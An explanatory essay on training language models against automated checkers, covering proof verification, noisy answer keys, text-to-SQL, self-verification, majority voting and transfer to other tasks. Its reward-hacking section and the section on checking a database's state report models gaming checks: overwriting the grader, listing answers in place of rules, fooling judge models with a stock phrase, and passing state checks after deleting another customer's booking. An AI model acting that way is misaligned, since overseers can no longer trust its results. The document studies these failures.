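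A mistranslation matters much more when someone wants the answer to the original problem. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand. Four of these required finding an answer before proving it, so a Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants had solved. Each took two to three days of further training on variations of the problem. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

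*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It also reports that AxiomProver and a third system, Aristotle, have written Lean solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

The remaining weakness is the statement, since Lean can't check whether it expresses what the person meant. If a translator includes two contradictory assumptions by mistake, anything can be proved from them, so the proof is worthless. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included empty statements of this sort and others that nobody could prove. They also cite a system that translated models' answers into formal statements and then tried to prove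 them. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct.

### Inspecting the state of an environment

Some tasks require the model to change a database, for example by booking a restaurant table or updating a customer's record. A script can then compare the database with what it should contain. A model that only claims to have made a booking gets no reward, because the booking isn't in the database.

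The script will miss anything it doesn't check. If it checks only for the new booking, it will pass a model that deleted another customer's booking to make room. Gupta and Joshi report a study of 13 leading models, which exploited such scripts at rates from 0 to 22.3 per cent. Such a script could confirm that a table was booked at the noodle bar, but the database wouldn't show whether the diner should have gone somewhere else.

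### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the checker rejects 5 per cent of correct answers and accepts 5 per cent of wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 are correct and 9,800 are wrong. The checker accepts 190 of the correct answers and 490 of the wrong ones, so 72 per cent of the 680 rewarded answers are wrong.

In general, if *p* is the true pass rate, *a* the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate,

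share of rewarded answers that are wrong = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p].

With both error rates at 5 per cent, this gives:

| True pass rate | Correct answers rewarded, per 10,000 attempts | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 90% | 8,550 | 50 | 0.6% |

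False positives cause nearly all of this. In the 2 per cent case, removing every false positive would lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 72 per cent to zero, while removing every false negative would lower it only to 71 per cent. So the same checker can be good enough for easy problems and very poor for the hard ones, which a model most needs to learn from.

How much harm this does depends on the training method. A developer who fine-tunes on the accepted answers would be training mostly on wrong solutions. GRPO, which compares answers within a group, is less affected. A correct answer receives an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05, a difference of 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. In general the difference is 1 − a − b, and while it is positive, training favours correct answers on average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards,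 which the false positives increase. In the 2 per cent case, the resulting push towards correct answers is about half as strong as it would be with a perfect checker.

That calculation assumes the errors are random, and some models can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without the errors. But the performance of a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, so one model's tolerance doesn't reliably predict another's.

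Systematic errors can be far worse, because a model can learn to trigger them. In a test on arithmetic problems, researchers made the word "python" trigger a false positive. Accuracy after training was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it didn't bring enough reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that developers should look at the pattern of a checker's errors, since an overall error rate doesn't show which answers it gets wrong.

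### Wrong answer keys

A checker that works perfectly can still misgrade answers if its answer key contains errors. Some researchers had concluded that such errors hardly matter in training. In one earlier experiment, a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5 per cent of the same model trained on correct ones.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sampled 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers from that experiment and found that eight were right. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the answer key listed only one, and in others the answer differed from the key only in how it was written. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used software and a second model to look for matches, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4 per cent of the data, which left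 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

Zhu and Kang then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on these problems and compared it with one trained on correct answers. The first model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. A model trained with random whole numbers as its answer key performed worse than before training. They also tried five algorithms that might have coped better with errors. With half the answers wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with correct answers.

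The wrong answers had come from the same base model, so training rewarded mistakes it was already inclined to make. Its average reward was therefore 149 per cent higher with the wrong answer key than with the right one. This helps to explain why the damage was greater than in the experiments with random errors. Unlike a randomly faulty checker, a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time.

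Small amounts of error do limited harm. When 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, the loss was about 1.5 points. However, some widely used datasets contain far more errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a set of database questions, found errors in 62 per cent and corrected these. Five larger models were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

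### Text-to-SQL

Those database questions come from a task called text-to-SQL. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. The model receives a question in English, a description of the tables and sometimes notes on what particular terms mean, and has to write a query that answers the question. The usual checker runs this query and a reference query on an example database and rewards the model if the results match.

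Two queries with different meanings can return the same results. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference query computed a customer's average order value, while the model's query computed the average price of the items ordered. For an order of two books at $10 and $20, the first gives $30 and the second $15. In the example database, each of that customer's orders contained a single item, so the two figures agreed and the model received the reward.

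To find out how common this was, Zhu, Choi and colleagues used a tool that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. Over 300 training steps, it found one for 32.8 per cent of the rewarded queries on average, and the share didn't fall as the model improved. Some of these queries might never fail on a real company's data, but each fails on at least one possible database.

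Many of the reference queries were also wrong. Zhu, Choi and colleagues had experts examine about 2,500 examples from BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL training set. The experts corrected 52.1 per cent of the reference queries, 26.2 per cent of the questions and 18.2 per cent of the accompanying notes. One question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query selected those with more than 10. Another asked how many products had been discontinued, which the database didn't record. In some examples the reference query returned nothing, so a model could earn full reward with any query that also returned nothing.

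Repairing the examples took several steps:

- A language model examined each one and suggested corrections.
- An expert checked the example independently before reading the model's report, then drafted a correction.
- A second expert checked the draft, and others stepped in if the two disagreed.
- A program confirmed that the new query returned something and that its result differed from the old one.

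The language model could not have done this alone because it found only 24.5 per cent of the errors, though 90.6 per cent of the errors it reported were real. Of the experts' first corrections, 16.2 per cent failed the second check, and some examples needed four rounds.

A Qwen model trained on the corrected examples was 11 to 16 per cent more accurate on checked versions of BIRD's test questions than one trained on the original data. When Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, they also lowered the reward for queries that the equivalence tool had refuted and penalised the model for ignoring the notes. In one case, a note defined "sodium-free" as no sodium, but the model had used less than 5. The model reached 93.0 per cent when it wrote 16 queries and chose the most common result, just above the 92.96 per cent recorded for people. The human score comes from a different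 set of BIRD questions, so the comparison is approximate.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that the model was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at a cost of $0.56 per task, 12 to 15 per cent of what those two models cost.

Text-to-SQL is a checkable task by ordinary standards, but it still needed a lot of human work. The experts had to work out what each question meant and what would count as an answer before the checker could grade the model's attempts.

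### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the checker without doing the task. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training strengthens any trick that earns a reward, just as it strengthens a good solution. But the model learns a trick only if it stumbles on it often enough and the trick works reliably.

Gupta and Joshi describe a set of logic puzzles in which models had to work out a general rule for sorting examples into categories. The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right category for each example, so some models just listed the examples with their categories. One model did so on 74 per cent of the hard puzzles. They also describe an experiment in which a model could overwrite the program that graded its code. The model eventually hacked the grader in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved 1.2 per cent of the tasks.

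Language models used as checkers are especially easy to fool. Some accept a response that contains only a colon or a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. When researchers trained a model using such a checker, 94 per cent of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

A check that isn't used in training can reveal the problem in these cases, which the developer can't see from the training reward because it keeps rising. In a study of code with weak tests, training raised the reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. A developer who adds those separate tests to the training reward will need new ones to judge the result.

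### The model as its own checker

Answer keys, tests and formal statements all take work to prepare, so researchers have tried letting the model judge its own answers. This can work if the model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap and define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

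Here *f* is the model that writes the answers and *g* is the model that judges them. The judge gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score û_g(x, y), and the function *w* turns that score into a weight, for example 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. The term f[w(û_g)] is the distribution of answers after this weighting, where each answer's probability is proportional to f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)). *J* is the average true quality of the answers. A model judges itself when *f* and *g* are the same.

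Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right and, when judging them, keeps 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64 per cent of the remaining answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40 per cent. If it kept half of each kind, 40 per cent of the remaining answers would still be right and the gap would be zero. Training on those answers would teach the model nothing about which answers are correct.

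Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of various sizes. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 per cent, and filtering raised this by 17.0 points. Filtering barely helped the smaller Qwen-2 models, which suggests that even a task with simple rules for checking can be too hard for a particular model to check.

The gains also run out. When models trained repeatedly on grade-school mathematics answers that they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Given many attempts at each problem, the models also solved fewer problems than before, probably because they had rejected some unusual but correct answers. These were 2024 models or older, and stricter filtering has since given better results.

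In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models mathematics, science and coding questions without the answers. In the strictest setting, the model wrote eight solutions to each question, then checked each solution five times for factual accuracy, five times for correctness and five times for "cycle consistency" (roughly, whether the solution fits the question asked). The model then trained only on solutions that passed all 15 checks.

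Requiring a solution to pass all 15 judgements is a strict test. If the judgements were independent, a solution with a 95 per cent chance of passing each one would pass them all 46 per cent of the time, while a solution with a 50 per cent chance would do so about three times in 100,000. However, the same model makes every judgement, so they aren't independent, and repeating the check won't help much if the model consistently accepts a particular error.

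After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and 6.7 points on another mathematics contest. Lee and Liang's headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics seems to be the sum of the two. Their figures of 11.1 points in science and 8.3 in coding also cover two tests each, so the average gain per test may be about half as large. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had smaller and less consistent gains. Training on unfiltered code made the 4-billion-parameter model worse, so the self-checking helped.

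### Training on majority votes

A model can also check itself by comparing its answers to the same question. CPMöbius, for example, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. This works when the model makes many different mistakes but tends to arrive at the same right answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that wrote 32 answers to each problem. On two of their three training sets, the model's best results matched those from training with a true answer key. On the third, a collection of 17,398 contest problems, it at first improved about as quickly as with the key. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at what Shafayat and colleagues put at 75 per cent of the level reached with the key, and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing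 nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

If a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, it can earn the highest possible reward on every problem by always answering "7". Once all its answers agree, they all receive the same reward, so nothing pushes it back towards solving the problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

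*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse to the problems on which the majority was wrong. As training reinforced these wrong answers, the majority was right less often, which produced more wrong answers to reinforce. Training became stable when the researchers left out the problems with wrong majorities. They needed the true answers to identify these problems, so the experiment showed the cause but did not provide a practical solution.

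Their practical method, which they call reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR), buys true answers for a few well-chosen problems. They measure the value of a true answer by how much it would change GRPO's advantages:

s = ‖A − Ã‖₂.

*A* is the list of advantages calculated from the true answer, and *Ã* is the list calculated from the majority vote.

If five of the eight attempts at summing the primes below 20 give 78, two give the correct 77 and one gives 58, the vote rewards the five wrong answers and makes the two correct ones less likely. Using the true answer reverses this, and s is about 5.3. If none of the eight attempts had been correct, s would be only about 2.8, because the true answer would stop the model from learning a mistake but there would be no correct attempt to reinforce. A human label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes finds the right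 answer but a wrong one wins the vote.

Calculating this score requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to estimate it. One predicts whether the majority is likely to be right, and the other predicts how valuable a label would be if the majority is wrong. The system trains on the majority answers rated likely to be right, requests labels for the most valuable of the remaining problems and drops the rest. With true answers for only 20 per cent of the problems, it did better than voting alone and closed much of the gap to training with all the true answers.

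### When checking needs the same missing fact

A model that can't solve a Sudoku can still detect that a row contains two 4s, because the grid and the rules provide everything needed to check a solution. But checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that lacks the fact has little to check its answer against.

Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5 per cent correctly, which left room to improve. Filtering its answers by its own judgement raised its accuracy by 0.28 points with one threshold and lowered it by 0.05 with another. No model gained as much as one point, and they classed the task as unimprovable by this method.

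*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests an exception. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it, so for a time a model could confirm the cure's name when someone suggested it but couldn't supply it.

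The two findings are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could tell a true statement from a false one that the researchers had supplied. Song and colleagues asked models to pick out errors in their own answers, which is harder because a model already rates its own errors as plausible.

Models also need some exposure to a fact to recognise it. Davidson and colleagues asked leading models from OpenAI and Google about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with plenty of coverage, the models could both give and recognise the right answer. With less coverage they could sometimes only recognise it, and with very little they could do neither. Models probably can't give or recognise the opening hours of a single noodle bar either, because, like the lottery numbers, they get very little coverage.

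If the model's training data didn't include those hours, repeated sampling and voting will produce only a guess based on noodle bars in general. Training on the vote would increase the model's confidence in that guess. Old hours in the training data can also cause errors. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as true. Such a model could tell someone that the noodle bar now closes on Mondays, then confirm that it is open on Mondays when asked to check.

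## How far gains from checkable tasks carry over to other tasks

Training a model on problems with checkable answers makes it better at the kind of problem it practises. Whether it also improves at other tasks depends partly on what the training changes. If the model learns new ways to reason from algebra, it might use them on a legal question. If it mostly becomes more reliable at what it could already do, any gain on another task will depend on whether that task needs the same skills.

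### Ability and reliability

To tell these apart, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt is *p*, its chance of solving that problem at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will nearly always fail on the first try, but it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

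Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@1024 at the same time. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the base model solves 40 of them half the time and the other 60 once in 200 attempts. Its pass@1 is 20.3 per cent and its pass@1024 is 99.6 per cent. After training, it solves 70 of the problems nine times in ten and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 has tripled to 63 per cent, but its pass@1024 has fallen to 70 per cent. The trained model is better for someone who asks each question once, but the base model is better for someone who can run 1,024 attempts and check the answers.

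Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy when a model had few attempts at a problem, but the base model solved more problems when both had many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL*, also from 2025, that prolonged training could widen the range of problems a model solves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why the two groups' results differed.

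When *k* is large, lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 64 per cent of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that gives many different answers may therefore benefit more from luck than a trained model that keeps giving the same one or two. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues which found that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change how base and trained models compare.

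### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in one set of experiments. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They then compared each model with the version before this training.

The most common result, especially on mathematics tests, was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had described. But on BoxNet, one of the puzzle generators in Reasoning Gym, training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, although its pass@1 fell.

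The base model's two BoxNet scores help to explain the gain. If each attempt had a 3.8 per cent chance of success on every puzzle, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model solved only about a third, so its chance on most of the rest must have been close to zero. After training, it could solve some of those. On mathematics tests, the base model could already solve most problems given enough attempts, which left fewer for training to make solvable and more that the model could lose the ability to solve.

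The results depended on the training data and the model as well as the test. On a set of programming contest problems, one version of Qwen improved at 1,024 attempts and the other got worse. Qwen and Gemma also moved in opposite directions on AIME 2025 after identical training on mathematics. Both results would have been hard to predict from the change in pass@1.

To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions from six tests and collected 16 answers to each question from the base Qwen and 16 from the version trained on mathematics. A language model then identified each answer's basic strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. On one programming question, the base model's answers used three strategies, while all 16 of the trained model's answers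 used binary search.

However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers (487 of 3,840) used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

That is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds. If the base model takes a route 5 per cent of the time, there is a 44 per cent chance that none of its 16 answers will use it, so many of the apparently new routes may be ones the base model takes only rarely. The binary search example fits this, since the base model had used binary search on the other question. Training may only have taught it to use the method more often.

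### Reweighting strategies

Cheng and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Let π₀ be the base model's probabilities, *M* the set of strategies that work on a new problem, and *S* the set that training favoured most, which are the ones that worked on the most training problems resembling the new one. Under idealised conditions, the chance that the trained model picks a working strategy is

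π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

In other words, training discards every strategy outside *S* and keeps the rest in their old proportions.

Suppose the base model would try algebra on a new problem 60 per cent of the time, a diagram 30 per cent and exhaustive search 10 per cent, and that a working strategy always gives the right answer. If training favours algebra and diagrams equally and eliminates exhaustive search, the trained model will try algebra 67 per cent of the time and a diagram 33 per cent. If only exhaustive search works on this problem, the success rate falls from 10 per cent to zero, and more attempts will not help. If training had favoured only exhaustive search instead, the success rate would have risen from 10 to 100 per cent.

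Training a model on mathematics can make it better or worse at other subjects. In the experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effects on coding, general knowledge and planning varied, and often Qwen improved where Gemma got worse, or the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model was riskier. It made Gemma worse at every kind of task outside mathematics, and made Qwen worse at some and better at others. Cheng and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that earns a reward, whereas fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the examples, which may suit a different model.

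Because the list of strategies is fixed from the start, this model can't show that real training never adds a strategy. It does show that reweighting alone could produce results like those on BoxNet, so a rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned a new way to reason.

### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

The evidence from small models contrasts with what the strongest systems did in 2026. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. 黄 (2026) reports in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*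 that OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model in October, some with proofs that Lean can check.

These results rule out the idea that models can only repeat solutions people have already written, but they don't show that training against a checker created the ability to find new ones. Judging that requires knowing what the base models could do with the same number of attempts.

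Asking whether the base model "could already" solve a problem only makes sense for a stated number of attempts. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a proof nobody has thought of, so with unlimited attempts it could find almost anything. That is useless if its chance on each attempt is one in a trillion trillion. Training that raises the chance from one in a trillion to one in a thousand has, for every practical purpose, created an ability.

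Discovery depends on coverage more than most uses of a model do, because someone with a proof checker can run thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed. If frontier training lost rare strategies as often as Cheng and colleagues' runs did, one would expect discovery to suffer, but any loss has been too small to prevent these results. The larger laboratories may preserve variety better, or larger base models and organised searches may make up for the loss. The discoveries all came from mathematics, so they are weak evidence about tasks without a checker.

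### From mathematics to conversation

Ordinary conversation is a stricter test of how far the gains carry over. A model trained on mathematics and one trained on human preferences usually differ in both their training prompts and their kind of reward, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two caused a difference in results. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two factors.

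Every run in the main experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and used PPO with the same settings, 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training. The prompts could be competition mathematics, questions on many subjects collected from the web (mostly science), or open-ended chat requests. The mathematics and web questions came with answer keys, so a checker could score the responses. A reward model could instead score the whole response without using an answer key.

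They measured conversational ability with two tests judged by another language model. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge picks the model's answer over a reference answer, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard does the same against answers from an early version of GPT-4. The table gives the main results as percentages.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
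|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
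| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and coding scores hardly depended on the kind of training. On MATH-500, the model trained on chat without an answer key scored within a point of the model trained on mathematics with a checker. On AIME it scored only 2.6 points lower, so the checker still helped with the hardest problems.

On conversation, however, the two models trained with a checker scored 29.9 and 35.1 on AlpacaEval, about half the 61.2 of the model trained on chat with a reward model. More checkable questions didn't seem to help, since General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

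Changing the reward alone was also not enough. On mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.7 on the web questions. Correct answers to a competition problem differ little in quality, so the reward model provides little training signal beyond correctness.

Some of the gain carried over to other tasks. Training on mathematics with a checker raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, a large improvement given that the training included no conversation. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer a question and stop.

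Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, is stranger. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, because only 1.8 per cent of the base model's answers had sound reasoning and a badly formatted result. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to about 20 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may give correct reasoning higher scores. Another explanation, in line with the reweighting theory, is that a short training run mostly brings out ability the base model already has, and many different rewards can do that.

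On AIME, these runs also beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. The losses that Cheng and colleagues found appeared at 1,024 attempts, so the two results are compatible.

Yin and colleagues combined the two kinds of training, training one model first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2 on MATH-500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than either stage achieved alone, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. When they reversed the order, the mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. Training with a checker can therefore reduce some of the conversational quality a model already has.

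### How far to trust the conversation scores

The pattern held when Yin and colleagues used a base model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval after chat training with a reward model, compared with 32.5 and 35.6 after training with a checker. But both models are small by current standards, and the runs were far shorter than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies without extended reasoning, the ability that long training against a checker seems to improve most. A checker's advantage in mathematics might well grow in a longer run.

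The larger doubt is how much the scores depend on the judge. When a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rescored three of the models on AlpacaEval, the two trained with a checker fell to 8.9 and 11.4, and the one trained on chat fell to 21.9. The order stayed the same, but the chat-trained model's lead over the model trained on mathematics shrank from 31 points to 13. The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, although it kept most of its lead on Arena-Hard after the scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

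Reward models and judge models both learn from data about which answers people or other models prefer, so training a model with a reward model prepares it fairly directly to be scored by a judge model. The experiment shows that training with a checker, which gives no such preparation, doesn't teach a model to write the answers that judges like. It doesn't show whether those answers are truer or more useful.

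### Do frontier systems follow one curve or two?

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that every capability it could measure, including "squishier" ones such as success on open-ended tasks, had followed the same curve, and that the curve had not yet begun to flatten. The company also argued that AI was already speeding up its own development and might eventually design its successors. That argument depends on whether models are improving at research judgement as well as at checkable work such as making code run faster.

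Anthropic's main figure for open-ended work comes from its engineers' sessions with Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, where an engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In the example Anthropic gives, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting responsible. Nobody had told it how to look, but once it proposed a fix, anyone could check whether the jobs still crashed. Many of these sessions may likewise have left the method open but had a checkable result.

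Another experiment tested judgement more directly. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A judge model that could see how the session ended rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. Models are getting better at avoiding people's mistakes, but these figures don't show that their judgement is better overall.

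Anthropic also reported that a team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score the results. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

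Anthropic concedes that choosing goals is still a weak point. But it argues that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which Claude handles well, and that models may eventually acquire judgement, just as they learned to explain jokes.

The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees with the single-curve reading and expects ability on tasks without a checker to level off at a lower plateau. The two positions are hard to tell apart while scores are still rising. Cheng and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their own training runs, to which they fitted two formulas. In one, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing used. The other has a ceiling:

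R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here *C* is the computing used, R₀ the starting score, *A* the ceiling, C_mid the computing at which the score is halfway from R₀ to *A*, and *B* the steepness of the climb. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas often fitted almost equally well. By step 350, the run on mathematics had stayed closer to the steady rise, while the run that included coding had flattened on several tests. A curve that hasn't flattened yet is therefore compatible with Ord's plateau.

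General benchmarks also do little to show how far gains carry over. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. But most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, so people who expect gains to carry over and people who doubt it would both predict faster progress on them. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

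### Tests on open-ended research

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study by a project called CRUX that all three worked on.

CRUX gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model learned from. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the agent's papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

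The agents handled the engineering well, debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgement about which ideas deserved more work. They started with sensible ideas, close to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

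The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. If AI reviewers could reliably distinguish good research from bad, developers could use their reviews as a reward to train models to do better research. CRUX couldn't test whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

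The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The study is good evidence that a gap existed in mid-2026, but two papers from one summer can't show that the gap is growing. That would require running the same test at several dates, and CRUX plans to repeat it with newer models.

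Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, obtained a similar result on a task that did have a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the group's InnovationEval, a test in which a model must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The paper's technique, self-distillation policy optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, apparently by reusing known methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

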